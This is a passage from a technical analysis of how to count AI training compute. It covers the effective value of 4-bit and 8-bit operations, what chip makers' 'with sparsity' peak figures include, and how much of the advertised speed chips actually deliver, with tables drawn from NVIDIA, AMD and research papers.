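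Even with fixed factors, the result depends on which 16-bit run is used for comparison. The figure of 3.6 × 10²² assumes a run with 6.4 billion parameters and 940 billion tokens. By the same law, a 16-bit run with a better balance of parameters and tokens could reach a loss of 2.14 with 3.2 × 10²² operations. A bigger problem is that the example applies factors from 30-million-parameter models to a model more than 300 times as large.

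### Evidence from large runs

At larger scale, researchers can rarely do dozens of runs, so they usually train one model in a low-precision format and one reference model, and compare the losses. FP8 is now common enough to serve as the reference. NVIDIA compared its 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 model with a baseline that followed DeepSeek's FP8 method and kept the first block of layers and the last two blocks in BF16.

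That comparison, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, covers 10 trillion tokens. The gap in loss stayed below 1% for most of the run, then widened to slightly more than 1.5% as NVIDIA lowered the learning rate (the size of each update) towards the end. The benchmark scores were much closer than the loss might suggest:

| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
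| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the lower coding scores. The higher GSM8K score is probably noise too, since there is no obvious reason for rounding to improve arithmetic. These benchmarks swing by two or three points in both directions, which makes them too coarse to show whether a run lost a third of its effective compute. Loss is the better measure of that.

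In a test that comes closer to measuring effective compute directly, NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 1.36 trillion tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. An MXFP4 operation was therefore worth about 0.74 of an NVFP4 operation, although both multiply 4-bit numbers and count the same in any system based on bit length.

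The same result allows a rough estimate for NVFP4 against BF16. If closing a gap in loss of one percentage point takes 36% more tokens, closing a gap of 1.5 points takes about 60% more. An NVFP4 operation would then be worth around 0.6 of a 16-bit one. The true figure could be lower, because each further improvement in loss takes more data than the last. The agreement with Quartet's 0.60 is partly luck, since NVIDIA used a different format and kept about 15% of the model in BF16.

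Better methods have since narrowed the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined parts of NVIDIA's recipe with newer techniques, including a less noisy way to keep gradients unbiased. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% in a small model by adding a correction called HCP to NVIDIA's recipe. In June 2026, NVIDIA said that Nemotron 3 Ultra was, to its knowledge, the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training.

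| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Reference | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, MXFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 2.5% |
| NVIDIA, NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% |
| NVIDIA, NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
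| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | BF16 | 0.59% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | BF16 copies | under 0.4% |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, because NVIDIA's references were short BF16 continuations of the same run, not a second model trained from scratch. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains that the continuations started after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, so each began with weights from 4-bit training, and each lasted less than 0.4% of the length of the full run. NVIDIA defends the method by saying that, in earlier tests, switching to BF16 closed most of the gap in loss with high-precision training.

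The details leave some doubt. The gap was still growing in the copies from 5 and 10 trillion tokens, from 0.27% to 0.33% in the first and from 0.28% to 0.34% in the second. In the copy from 16 trillion tokens it shrank to 0.03%, but only because training had begun to diverge in both versions. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop that instability, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not sustaining it.

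### The layers that stay at 16 bits

Better recipes have not always removed the need for some 16-bit layers. When Agrusa and colleagues used NVFP4 in every linear layer of their 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, even with their improved recipe. When they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16, training remained stable to 1 trillion tokens.

The failure came late enough that a short test would have missed it. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. This is a reason to distrust the efficiency factors measured in small training runs. The longest run behind Quartet's 0.64 and 0.94 used only 12 billion tokens.

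Yet *Dory1.0-4B* trained for far longer without exempting those layers from NVFP4. After 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, training continued in BF16 up to 6 trillion, so it used 16-bit precision for about a quarter of the tokens. NVIDIA recommends a similar switch for anyone who needs the lowest loss, because moving to BF16 while the learning rate falls removes much of the gap in loss. Dory also has an unusual architecture, a "looped normalized GPT", which may tolerate rounding better than NVIDIA's models do.

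Efficiency factors for complete runs cover a mix of operations at different precisions. If 85% of a model's operations have 4-bit inputs and the rest are 16-bit, an overall factor of 0.6 implies that a 4-bit operation is worth about 0.53 of a 16-bit one, assuming that the contributions of the two kinds add up. They probably don't, since the 16-bit layers are there to keep the whole run from failing.

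### Very long training

In the scaling law from Castro and colleagues, rounding reduces a model's effective parameter count, which raises the lowest loss the model can reach. Training on more tokens shrinks the formula's data term but can't restore the lost capacity. This matters when a company trains a fairly small model on a huge amount of data to make it cheap to run.

The 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example can also be compared with a 16-bit model of the same size, instead of a smaller one. After 1 trillion tokens of 4-bit training, the law predicts the same loss as 530 billion tokens of 16-bit training, so the 4-bit run counts as 53% of its nominal compute. After 10 trillion tokens, the 16-bit model would need only 2.1 trillion to match it, or 21%. By this comparison, most of the additional 4-bit training would have been wasted, even though both efficiency factors are unchanged.

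Kumar and colleagues concluded that the best precision for a model of fixed size rises with the logarithm of the compute budget, so heavily trained models should use more bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* predicts that beyond a critical number of tokens, further low-precision training makes the model worse. This happens because the extra loss from low precision grows with D^β, where D is the number of training tokens, while the benefit of more data shrinks. Larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all raise the critical number.

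So far, the large runs show no clear sign of such a turning point. NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-parameter model on more than 800 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling. The gap to FP8 widened near the end, but the learning rate was also lower by then, and NVIDIA's results don't separate its effect from that of the amount of data. It may well be that long training favours more bits, as the laws predict, but that the problem becomes serious later than they predict, because the methods used in the large runs control errors better.

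### Reinforcement learning

All of these laws predict how well a model fits a fixed body of text, so none of them covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training reinforces the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning aims for a higher reward, which depends on the task and on the model's ability at the start, and it has no equivalent loss to hold constant.

The mix of operations also differs, because a large part of the compute can go into generating attempts, which takes only forward passes. Quartet's eff_N describes how forward rounding affects the fit to text, and there is no particular reason to expect it to describe the effect on the quality of attempts at a coding problem. Nemotron 3 Ultra went through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so even a perfect factor for its pretraining would not convert all of its training compute.

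### Weights with two or three values

The laws are also unreliable for the shortest number formats. Panferov and colleagues found capacities of about 0.1 or less in extreme 2-bit cases, where their rule for combining formats became less accurate. They say that 2-bit and ternary formats may need separate fits. A ternary weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits, and a binary weight has two possible values.

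BitNet is the best-known family of such models. Kumar and colleagues consider its success with ternary weights consistent with their law, because weights tolerate rounding better than other parts of a model. They add that BitNet's developers changed the architecture, the learning rate and other settings to keep training stable, so a law fitted to ordinary models can't be used to estimate BitNet's efficiency. *QuEST* demonstrates stable training at even lower precision, with 1 bit for both weights and activations.

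Ternary weights also make the operations harder to count. Multiplying a number by −1, 0 or 1 requires no multiplier, because the number is only subtracted, skipped or added. On current chips, however, training with low-precision weights and higher-precision activations saves no compute, because the matrix multiplication still runs at the higher precision. A run with 16-bit activations therefore uses 16-bit operations, even if the finished model has ternary weights.

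### Rounding a finished model

Many models that people download in 4-bit form were trained at higher precision. Their developers rounded the weights afterwards, a step called post-training quantisation. This saves memory and makes the models faster to run, but it doesn't change the operations used to train them.

The damage also follows a different law. Kumar and colleagues rounded the weights of their trained models to several bit lengths and found that the added loss increases with the amount of training data. With their fitted constants, doubling the tokens raises the added loss by about 42%, doubling the parameters cuts it by about 21%, and removing one more bit multiplies it by more than five. Once a model has trained on enough data, further training at 16 bits makes its rounded version worse, even though the unrounded version keeps improving. They tentatively suggest that a heavily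 trained model stores more information in each weight, so each rounding error destroys more of it. Models trained at low precision suffer less from later rounding because they have already adapted to similar errors.

Castro and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 7-billion-parameter model using perplexity, which rises with loss, so lower is better. The BF16 model had a perplexity of 16.40. Rounding that model to MXFP4 after training raised its perplexity to 18.19, while training in MXFP4 from the start with Quartet gave 17.77.

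A single model can also be trained in low precision and quantised afterwards. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4, but the finished model exists in a BF16 version and in an NVFP4 version that NVIDIA made by quantising it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the BF16 version scored 56.4% and the NVFP4 version 53.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Both versions took essentially the same training compute, so a released model's number format is a poor guide to how to count its training operations.

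## What do performance figures "with sparsity" count?

A performance figure "with sparsity" counts both the multiplications a chip performs and the multiplications by zero that it skips. For the H100 in FP8, this raises the advertised peak from 1,979 to 3,958 trillion operations per second. The chip can finish certain matrix multiplications at the higher rate, but it performs only half of the operations counted.

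### Pruning a row of eight weights

NVIDIA introduced the feature with the A100. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) explains the rule behind it, 2:4 structured sparsity, which requires at least two of every four consecutive values to be zero. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so software has to set some of them to zero, a step called pruning. The table shows an invented row of eight weights and the eight inputs it multiplies.

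| Position in group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight after pruning | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

1. In each group of four, software sets the two weights closest to zero to exactly zero.
2. It stores the other four weights (0.9, −0.6, 0.7 and −0.8) with their positions (0 and 3, then 1 and 2). Each position takes two bits.
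3. The tensor core uses the positions to pick out the matching inputs, which are 1, 1, 3 and 1.
4. It multiplies and adds: 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6.

The original row needed eight multiply-accumulates, or 16 operations. The pruned row needs only 8 operations and can finish in half the time, but a peak figure "with sparsity" still counts 16. By that count, an H100 running at its FP8 peak with sparsity for a day does 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations, twice as many as it actually performs.

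Pruning also changed the answer, which was 2.15 with all eight weights. A pruned network therefore usually needs more training to recover.

The hardware can use the pattern in only one of the two matrices. Extra zeros don't help further, because the format stores two values per group even if three or all four are zero. Memory use falls by less than half because the format must also store the positions of those two values. Mishra and colleagues put the saving at about 44% for 16-bit values and 38% for 8-bit values. By the same calculation, it would be 25% for 4-bit values.

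### Sparse peaks that are less than double

For several generations, the sparse peak was exactly twice the dense one, but this is no longer true of 4-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's newest chips. The table gives rates per chip in petaFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations per second. The B200 and B300 figures come from NVIDIA's specifications for its GB200 and GB300 racks, and are about 11% higher per chip than the figures for the eight-chip servers in the earlier table.

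| Chip and format | Dense peak | Sparse peak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 2 |
| H100, FP8 | 1.979 | 3.958 | 2 |
| B200, FP4 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| B300, FP4 | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 35 | 50 | 1.43 |

With the B300, NVIDIA raised only the dense FP4 rate, so something other than the number of multipliers probably limits the sparse rate. The limit may be the supply of inputs, because a sparse multiplication must read twice as many inputs for each product it computes.

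The change is easy to miss. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025) listed the chip at 15 petaFLOPS dense and 30 sparse. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 GPU fastest AI chip* gives the correct figures, 15 dense and 20 sparse.

NVIDIA's specification table for Rubin lists a headline rate of 50 petaFLOPS for "NVFP4 Inference" and 35 petaFLOPS for "NVFP4 Training". Footnotes identify the inference rate as sparse and the training rate as dense. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* presents these rates as 5 and 3.5 times Blackwell's. Both multiples imply a Blackwell rate of 10 petaFLOPS, which is its dense rate. Rubin's sparse rate is only 2.5 times Blackwell's sparse rate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) repeated the fivefold figure.

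The gap is very large across many chips. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips at 2,000 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS) for inference and 1,400 for training. The difference of 600 exaFLOPS is nearly four times the 160 exaFLOPS the whole data centre could reach in BF16.

### Measured speed-ups

Single matrix multiplications come closest to the advertised gain. Mishra and colleagues measured a nearly twofold speed-up for large INT8 multiplications on an A100, and less for smaller ones. Speed-ups measured later on newer chips are smaller. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (Haziza, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.5 to 1.7 times for FP8 on an H100, and *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.4 to 1.5 times.

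Whole models gain less, because only some of their work can use the sparse hardware. If a fraction f of the running time becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Most experiments apply 2:4 sparsity to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. If these layers take half of the time and run 1.5 times as fast, the whole model runs 1.2 times as fast. Even with the full doubling that 2:4 sparsity allows, the model would run only 1.33 times as fast.

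In *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured the gain at every level, using GPT-2 models on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

| Source | What became faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | one feed-forward layer | up to 1.7 |
| Haziza and colleagues | one feed-forward layer | up to 1.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | one block (attention and feed-forward) | about 1.3 in most cases |
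| Hu and colleagues | whole training run, 124 to 774 million parameters | 1.18 to 1.21 |
| Madhyastha and colleagues | whole training run, 405 billion parameters (estimate) | 1.2 |

Training is harder to speed up than inference. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose of the same weights, so the zeros have to fit the 2:4 pattern along both rows and columns. Each 4 × 4 block of weights must keep exactly two values in every row and column, which only 90 arrangements satisfy. The best arrangement changes with the weights, and searching for it takes time. Hu and colleagues wrote a faster search and ran it only once every 40 steps.

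### What pruning costs in accuracy

Mishra and colleagues pruned finished networks and then repeated the whole training run with the pruned weights held at zero. Most networks regained their full accuracy. The image classifier ResNet-50 scored 76.1% before pruning and 76.2% after retraining, and the language model BERT-Large got the same score on a question-answering test. Some small image networks lost up to 4 points until the researchers rearranged the columns of weights so that fewer large values fell into the same group. The method speeds up the finished model but doubles the training time, so it can't reduce training compute.

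Hu and colleagues trained with 2:4 sparsity from the start instead, and switched to ordinary dense training for the last sixth of the run. They describe the result as lossless because average scores on GLUE, a set of language tests, were as good as those of dense models. But the loss on held-out text was higher, and the gap grew with the size of the model:

| Parameters | Loss, dense | Loss, 2:4 | Increase |
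|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.907 | 2.952 | 1.5% |
| 350 million | 2.618 | 2.688 | 2.7% |
| 774 million | 2.493 | 2.564 | 2.8% |
| 1.56 billion | 2.399 | 2.489 | 3.8% |

Comparisons of 4-bit and 8-bit training showed that loss is the more sensitive measure. A 3.8% gap in loss is more than twice the 1.5% gap that NVIDIA found between NVFP4 and BF16, and switching from BF16 to FP4 on a B200 quadruples the peak rate instead of doubling it.

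Another of their experiments helps show what a skipped multiplication is worth. They trained a small BERT model in several ways, including a dense version with feed-forward layers half as wide. Those layers perform about as many operations as the feed-forward layers in a 2:4 version.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Dense, full width | 2.067 |
| 2:4, with the last sixth of training dense | 2.097 |
| 2:4 throughout | 2.117 |
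| Dense, half width | 2.128 |

The model with 2:4 sparsity throughout closed only about a fifth of the gap between the half-width and full-width models. The skipped multiplications therefore had some value in this test, but far less than a sparse peak implies by counting them in full. Two older methods of 2:4 training had nearly the same loss, 2.118. On a small translation model, the method of Hu and colleagues matched the dense loss, although that run also ended with dense training.

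Madhyastha and colleagues found a similar penalty in a model with 1 billion parameters. Keeping the weights of both feed-forward matrices sparse throughout training raised the loss from 2.758 to 2.844. They removed the penalty by training densely for part of the run, but larger models needed more dense training. Their best recipe, which also made the activations sparse, used equal numbers of sparse and dense steps at 1 billion parameters, but 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones at 7 billion.

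They estimate that this recipe makes training 1.35 times as fast for the smaller model and 1.39 times as fast for the larger one. The second estimate is hard to reconcile with the number of steps. If the dense baseline also took 48,000 steps, the speed-up couldn't exceed 1.26 even if the sparse steps took no time. If a sparse step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, as they estimate, the speed-up would be about 1.13.

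### Zeros that appear without pruning

Activations can be sparse without pruning, depending on the activation function, which is applied to each value between the two matrix multiplications of a feed-forward layer. Squared ReLU turns every negative value into zero and squares the rest. Haziza and colleagues found that about half of the activations were zero at the start of training, rising to between 85% and 98% later on. They don't explain why the share rose.

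With so many zeros, most groups of four already satisfy the 2:4 rule. Where a group had more than two non-zero values, Haziza and colleagues kept the two largest, which discarded about 1% of the non-zero values. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 63 billion tokens, and it reached a perplexity of 2.652, compared with 2.651 for dense training. Madhyastha and colleagues also found no loss from 2:4 activations in their 1-billion-parameter model. But Haziza and colleagues simulated the sparsity in software and did not measure a speed-up for a whole training run.

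The result depended on several precautions. Haziza and colleagues trained densely for the first 1,000 steps and left 5% of the features dense in the backward pass. They also shuffled the tokens, because neighbouring tokens tend to activate the same features. Without shuffling, perplexity rose to 2.919.

Most language models can't use this method as they are. According to the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), they usually have smoother activation functions, such as GELU and Swish, which shrink small values without setting them to zero. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, which uses squared ReLU, is one exception. *ELAS* (2026) applies 2:4 activation sparsity to models that save memory by replacing each large weight matrix with two thin ones.

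A dense count can also include useless work. If squared ReLU makes 90% of a model's activations zero, ordinary hardware still performs all the multiplications by zero, and each one counts as an operation. A dense figure counts the multiplications the chip performs, whether or not their results matter, while a sparse figure also counts the ones it skips.

None of these experiments trained a sparse model with more than 7 billion parameters. NVIDIA uses the dense rate for training in its Rubin specifications. Unless a developer reports otherwise, it is safer to assume that a large training run used dense matrix multiplications.

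### Mixture-of-experts and sparse attention

Mixture-of-experts models also skip most of their possible multiplications, because a router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The usual count of training compute excludes the skipped multiplications. For example, the total for Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining covers only the tenth of its parameters that are active for each token. Counting the unused experts, as a sparse peak counts skipped zeros, would raise the total from 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations to 6.6 × 10²⁵.

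A 2:4 matrix has zeros scattered through it, so the chip needs special circuits to skip them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the program doesn't run the unused experts, and the multiplications inside the chosen ones are dense, so the right peak to use is the dense one.

The same reasoning applies to sparse attention, in which a model compares each token with only some of the earlier tokens. A count of the operations performed excludes the comparisons the model skips.

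Rubin has a feature that sounds similar but works differently. According to NVIDIA, the chip first computes all the attention scores densely, then compresses them into the 2:4 pattern, which lets it skip half of the multiplications in the next matrix product. A sparse peak figure counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them.

Madhyastha and colleagues combine the two approaches with a format called Venom. A router groups similar tokens so that whole columns of activations can be dropped for each group, and the remaining columns follow the 2:4 pattern. In the sparsest setting they list, only 2 of every 64 values remain. A peak that counted all the skipped multiplications would be 32 times the dense rate, but their measured speed-ups reach only about 7 times.

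### The case for sparse figures

Figures with sparsity are most useful for inference. A company may prune a model once and then run it for months, so the time saved can outweigh the extra training, as Mishra and colleagues point out. A buyer who plans to do this needs to know which chips can skip the zeros left by pruning.

NVIDIA says that Rubin also makes sparsity much less inconvenient to use. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claims that most models need no changes or further training and that users can turn sparsity on with a software flag. NVIDIA also presented test scores close to those of dense models. The evidence comes from NVIDIA's own tests, one of which compared two generated images and which ServeTheHome calls a handpicked data point.

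Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* argues against sparsity because it tends to reduce accuracy, takes extra effort in training, and makes hardware and software more complex. Qualcomm prefers to use fewer bits, citing its own research, which found that quantisation generally works better than pruning. Qualcomm has a commercial interest in this view, since it normally advertises its chips with dense figures. Qualcomm's rule that a sparse figure is twice the dense one is out of date for the B300 and Rubin.

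Even for inference, the makers can claim more than their argument supports. On its H100 page, NVIDIA says that TF32 can reach "one petaflop" with "zero code changes". Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university's copy of the specifications, lists 989 trillion operations per second for TF32 with sparsity and half that without it. An existing program with ordinary weights would therefore peak at about 495 trillion. Going faster would require pruning the weights and storing them in the compressed format.

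The dense rate is the better choice for totaling training compute or comparing hardware stocks. It is a limit on what the chip can actually perform, and it applies to any model. US export controls also use the dense rate.

### How to recognise a sparse figure

The words "sparse" or "with sparsity" are often in a footnote, so the first thing to look for is an asterisk or a superscript. In NVIDIA's Rubin table, the footnote number follows the word "Inference". If a table gives two rates separated by a bar, the larger one is the sparse rate. NVIDIA puts it first, and Wccftech puts it second.

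A table may give both sparse and dense rates for one format but only the sparse rate for another. NVIDIA's table for the GB300 rack lists "1440 | 1080" petaFLOPS for FP4, where the second figure is dense, and a single figure of 720 for FP8. The 720 is sparse, since each of the rack's 72 chips has a dense FP8 peak of 5 petaFLOPS, or 360 in total. Dividing 1,080 by 720 makes FP4 look 1.5 times as fast as FP8, but the dense FP4 rate is three times the dense FP8 rate.

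The same figure can be a sparse rate in one format and a dense rate in another. On an H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second is both the sparse BF16 rate and the dense FP8 rate, and 989 trillion is both the sparse TF32 rate and the dense BF16 rate. Readers need both the format and the footnote to tell which rate a figure refers to.

If only the sparse rate is available, halving it gives the right dense rate for the A100, H100 and B200. For the newer B300 and Rubin, halving understates the dense FP4 peak by about 30%, giving 10 petaFLOPS instead of 15 for a B300 and 25 instead of 35 for a Rubin.

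## How much of the advertised speed do chips deliver at each precision?

A dense peak assumes that every multiplier is busy on every clock cycle. Large matrix multiplications usually reach between a third and three quarters of that peak, and they tend to reach a smaller share in lower-precision formats. A whole training step gains even less from lower precision, because only part of the step is matrix multiplication. Moving from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak of most chips, but in NVIDIA's own tests it made training only 1.24 to 1.53 times as fast.

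### Measured matrix multiplications

In *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) tested two NVIDIA chips and AMD's MI300X for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of their matrix sizes came from Meta's training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They filled the matrices with random numbers from a bell curve, cleared the chip's cache between runs and took the median speed. The table gives rates in trillions of operations per second. The MI300X's FP8 peak comes from SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100*.

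| Chip | Format | Dense peak | Measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | BF16 | 989.5 | about 720 | 73% |
| H100 and H200 | FP8 | 1,979 | about 1,280 | 65% |
| MI300X | BF16 | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |
| MI300X | FP8 | 2,615 | about 990 | 38% |

FP8 was about 1.78 times as fast as BF16 on the NVIDIA chips and 1.60 times as fast on the MI300X. The MI300X's advertised peak is about a third higher than the H100's in both formats, but its measured speed was 14% lower in BF16 and more than a fifth lower in FP8.

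Software explains part of AMD's shortfall. The MI300X figures come from a custom build that an AMD engineer prepared, and the public version was even slower. For a few months, two PyTorch commands for the same multiplication ran at different speeds because one called a less optimised library. The measurement method also matters. Another benchmark put the MI300X close to the H100, but according to Patel and colleagues, it reported the fastest run instead of the median and didn't clear the cache properly.

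AMD now distinguishes a chip's theoretical peak from two measured rates, as Evan Masters explains on its developer blog (*Posts by Evan Masters*). One is the best sustained rate over a range of matrix sizes, and the other is the typical rate on a fixed set of sizes chosen before the test. Masters writes that the gap between the peak and the best sustained rate has widened on chips designed for machine learning.

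The best evidence for Blackwell comes from *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026), a study of FP64 emulation. It tested large INT8, FP8 and FP4 multiplications on a B200, a B300 and an RTX PRO 6000. Almost all the multiplications reached at least half of the datasheet peak, while ordinary FP64 reached at least three quarters of its own, much lower peak.

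The exception was FP4 on the B300, which had the highest advertised rate of the three. It reached less than a third of its peak with one NVIDIA library. With a newer version of another NVIDIA library, it reached 48% for matrices with 8,192 rows and 52% for matrices with 16,384. If the peak is the 15 petaFLOPS implied by NVIDIA's rack specifications, 52% is about 7.8 petaFLOPS, which is less than the B200's theoretical peak of 10 petaFLOPS.

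To reach the full 4-bit rate on these chips, a program also has to use the block-scaled matrix instruction, because the ordinary one handles 4-bit numbers at the 8-bit rate. Mazumder and colleagues didn't need block scaling, so they used the block-scaled instruction with every scale set to 1.

There seem to be no comparable public measurements for each number format on AMD's newer MI355X, Google's TPUs or Rubin. Rubin's first results in MLPerf, the main industry benchmark, were for inference, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*.

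### Why shorter formats fall further below their peaks

One cause is power, because a chip that reaches its power limit has to slow its clock. In Chen and colleagues' hardware model, a 4-bit operation took 0.55 times the energy of an 8-bit one, so doing twice as many in the same time would take 10% more power. A chip already at its power limit in FP8 could therefore run FP4 only about 1.8 times as fast, however many 4-bit multipliers it had. The B300's FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak, so this limit would leave much of the extra hardware idle. This calculation is rough, since real chips also spend power on other things, but it fits the low share of its advertised FP4 speed that the B300 delivers.

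The MI355X runs FP6 on the same circuits as FP4 and has the same peak speed for both, but SemiAnalysis expects FP6 to be at least 20% slower in practice because of power.

Memory bandwidth is a second limit, and it can become the main one when the arithmetic speeds up. Suppose an H100 multiplies two square matrices with 1,024 rows, reads each input from memory once and writes the result in BF16. Its memory moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

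| Inputs | Time for arithmetic at peak | Data moved | Time to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.17 microseconds | 6.3 million bytes | 1.88 microseconds |
| FP8 | 1.09 microseconds | 4.2 million bytes | 1.25 microseconds |

The chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the multiplication takes. In BF16 the arithmetic is slower, and in FP8 the data transfer is. Switching from BF16 to FP8 makes the multiplication at most 1.73 times as fast, because the result still takes 16 bits per number. With 4,096 rows, the arithmetic takes more than three times as long as the data transfer in either format, so memory would not be the limit.

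Block scaling also adds work that BF16 doesn't need, because the chip has to compute scale factors and repack the numbers before each multiplication. AMD's MXFP4 training method first mixes the values in each block to spread out unusually large ones, and stores the results by row and by column for the different multiplications in training. AMD combined all these steps into one program on the chip because writing the intermediate results to memory would have become a bottleneck (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*).

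Using more scale factors reduces the speedup from low precision. *Pre-Training Large Language Models with FP8* (Baisya, 2025) cites tests of PyTorch's FP8 software on eight H100s, in which training sped up by about 25% with one scale factor per matrix but only 10% with one per row.

All of this overhead takes up a larger share of the time when matrices are small. Doubling the dimensions of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic needed to multiply them by eight, but the numbers to scale and move by only four. Castro and colleagues saw this effect when a 7-billion-parameter model processed prompts on an RTX 5090, a consumer card. MXFP4's speedup over FP8 grew with the number of prompts processed together, then levelled off at 1.41 times with 128 prompts.

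### What happens to a whole training step

Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds in BF16, with 80 spent on matrix multiplication and 20 on other work, such as normalisation, optimiser updates and waiting for other chips. The first three rows below use ratios of peak speeds. The last three use the ratio that Patel and colleagues measured on the H100, then add two invented but plausible overheads.

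| Case | Matrix multiplication | Scale factors | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 8-bit, twice as fast | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 1.67 |
| 4-bit, four times as fast | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit, 1.78 times as fast | 45 | 0 | 20 | 65 | 1.54 |
| The same, plus 5 ms for scale factors | 45 | 5 | 20 | 70 | 1.43 |
| The same, with 10 ms of multiplications left in BF16 | 49.4 | 5 | 20 | 74.4 | 1.34 |

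Each halving of the bits saves less time than the one before. Going from 16 bits to 8 saves 40 milliseconds, and going from 8 to 4 saves only 20 more. Even if the chip delivers the full ratio of peak speeds, the second halving makes the step only 1.5 times faster, because matrix multiplication takes up only two thirds of the 8-bit step. Infinitely fast multiplication would still leave 20 milliseconds, so the total speed-up could never exceed fivefold.

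### FP8 against BF16 in training

NVIDIA compared FP8 with BF16 in whole training runs using its NeMo software. On H100s, with one scale factor per matrix, FP8 was 1.30 times as fast for a model with 8 billion parameters, 1.43 times for 70 billion and 1.53 times for 405 billion. Larger models have larger matrices and spend more of their time multiplying them. If the converted multiplications all ran 1.78 times as fast, they would have to take up 53%, 69% and 79% of the BF16 step time to produce these speedups. The table's assumption of 80% is therefore reasonable for very large models but too high for small ones.

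On B200s, the speedups with MXFP8 ranged from 1.28 to 1.37 times, with the highest for a 340-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA suggests that the extra memory traffic from MXFP8's block scales limits the speedup for mid-sized models. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) says that MXFP8 has twice the throughput of BF16 on Blackwell. That matches the ratio of peak speeds, but a developer who used it to plan a training run would overestimate the speed by about 50%.

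Some reported gains are smaller. NVIDIA's *FP8 Training in NeMo AutoModel* reports a 1.24-times speedup on eight H100s and says that FP8 speeds up training only when most of the matrices are large. Baisya found a 10–15% improvement on B200s. On the MI300X, FP8 training was at first slower than BF16, and Patel and colleagues got it working well only after AMD's engineers fixed the software.

### FP4 in the MLPerf benchmark

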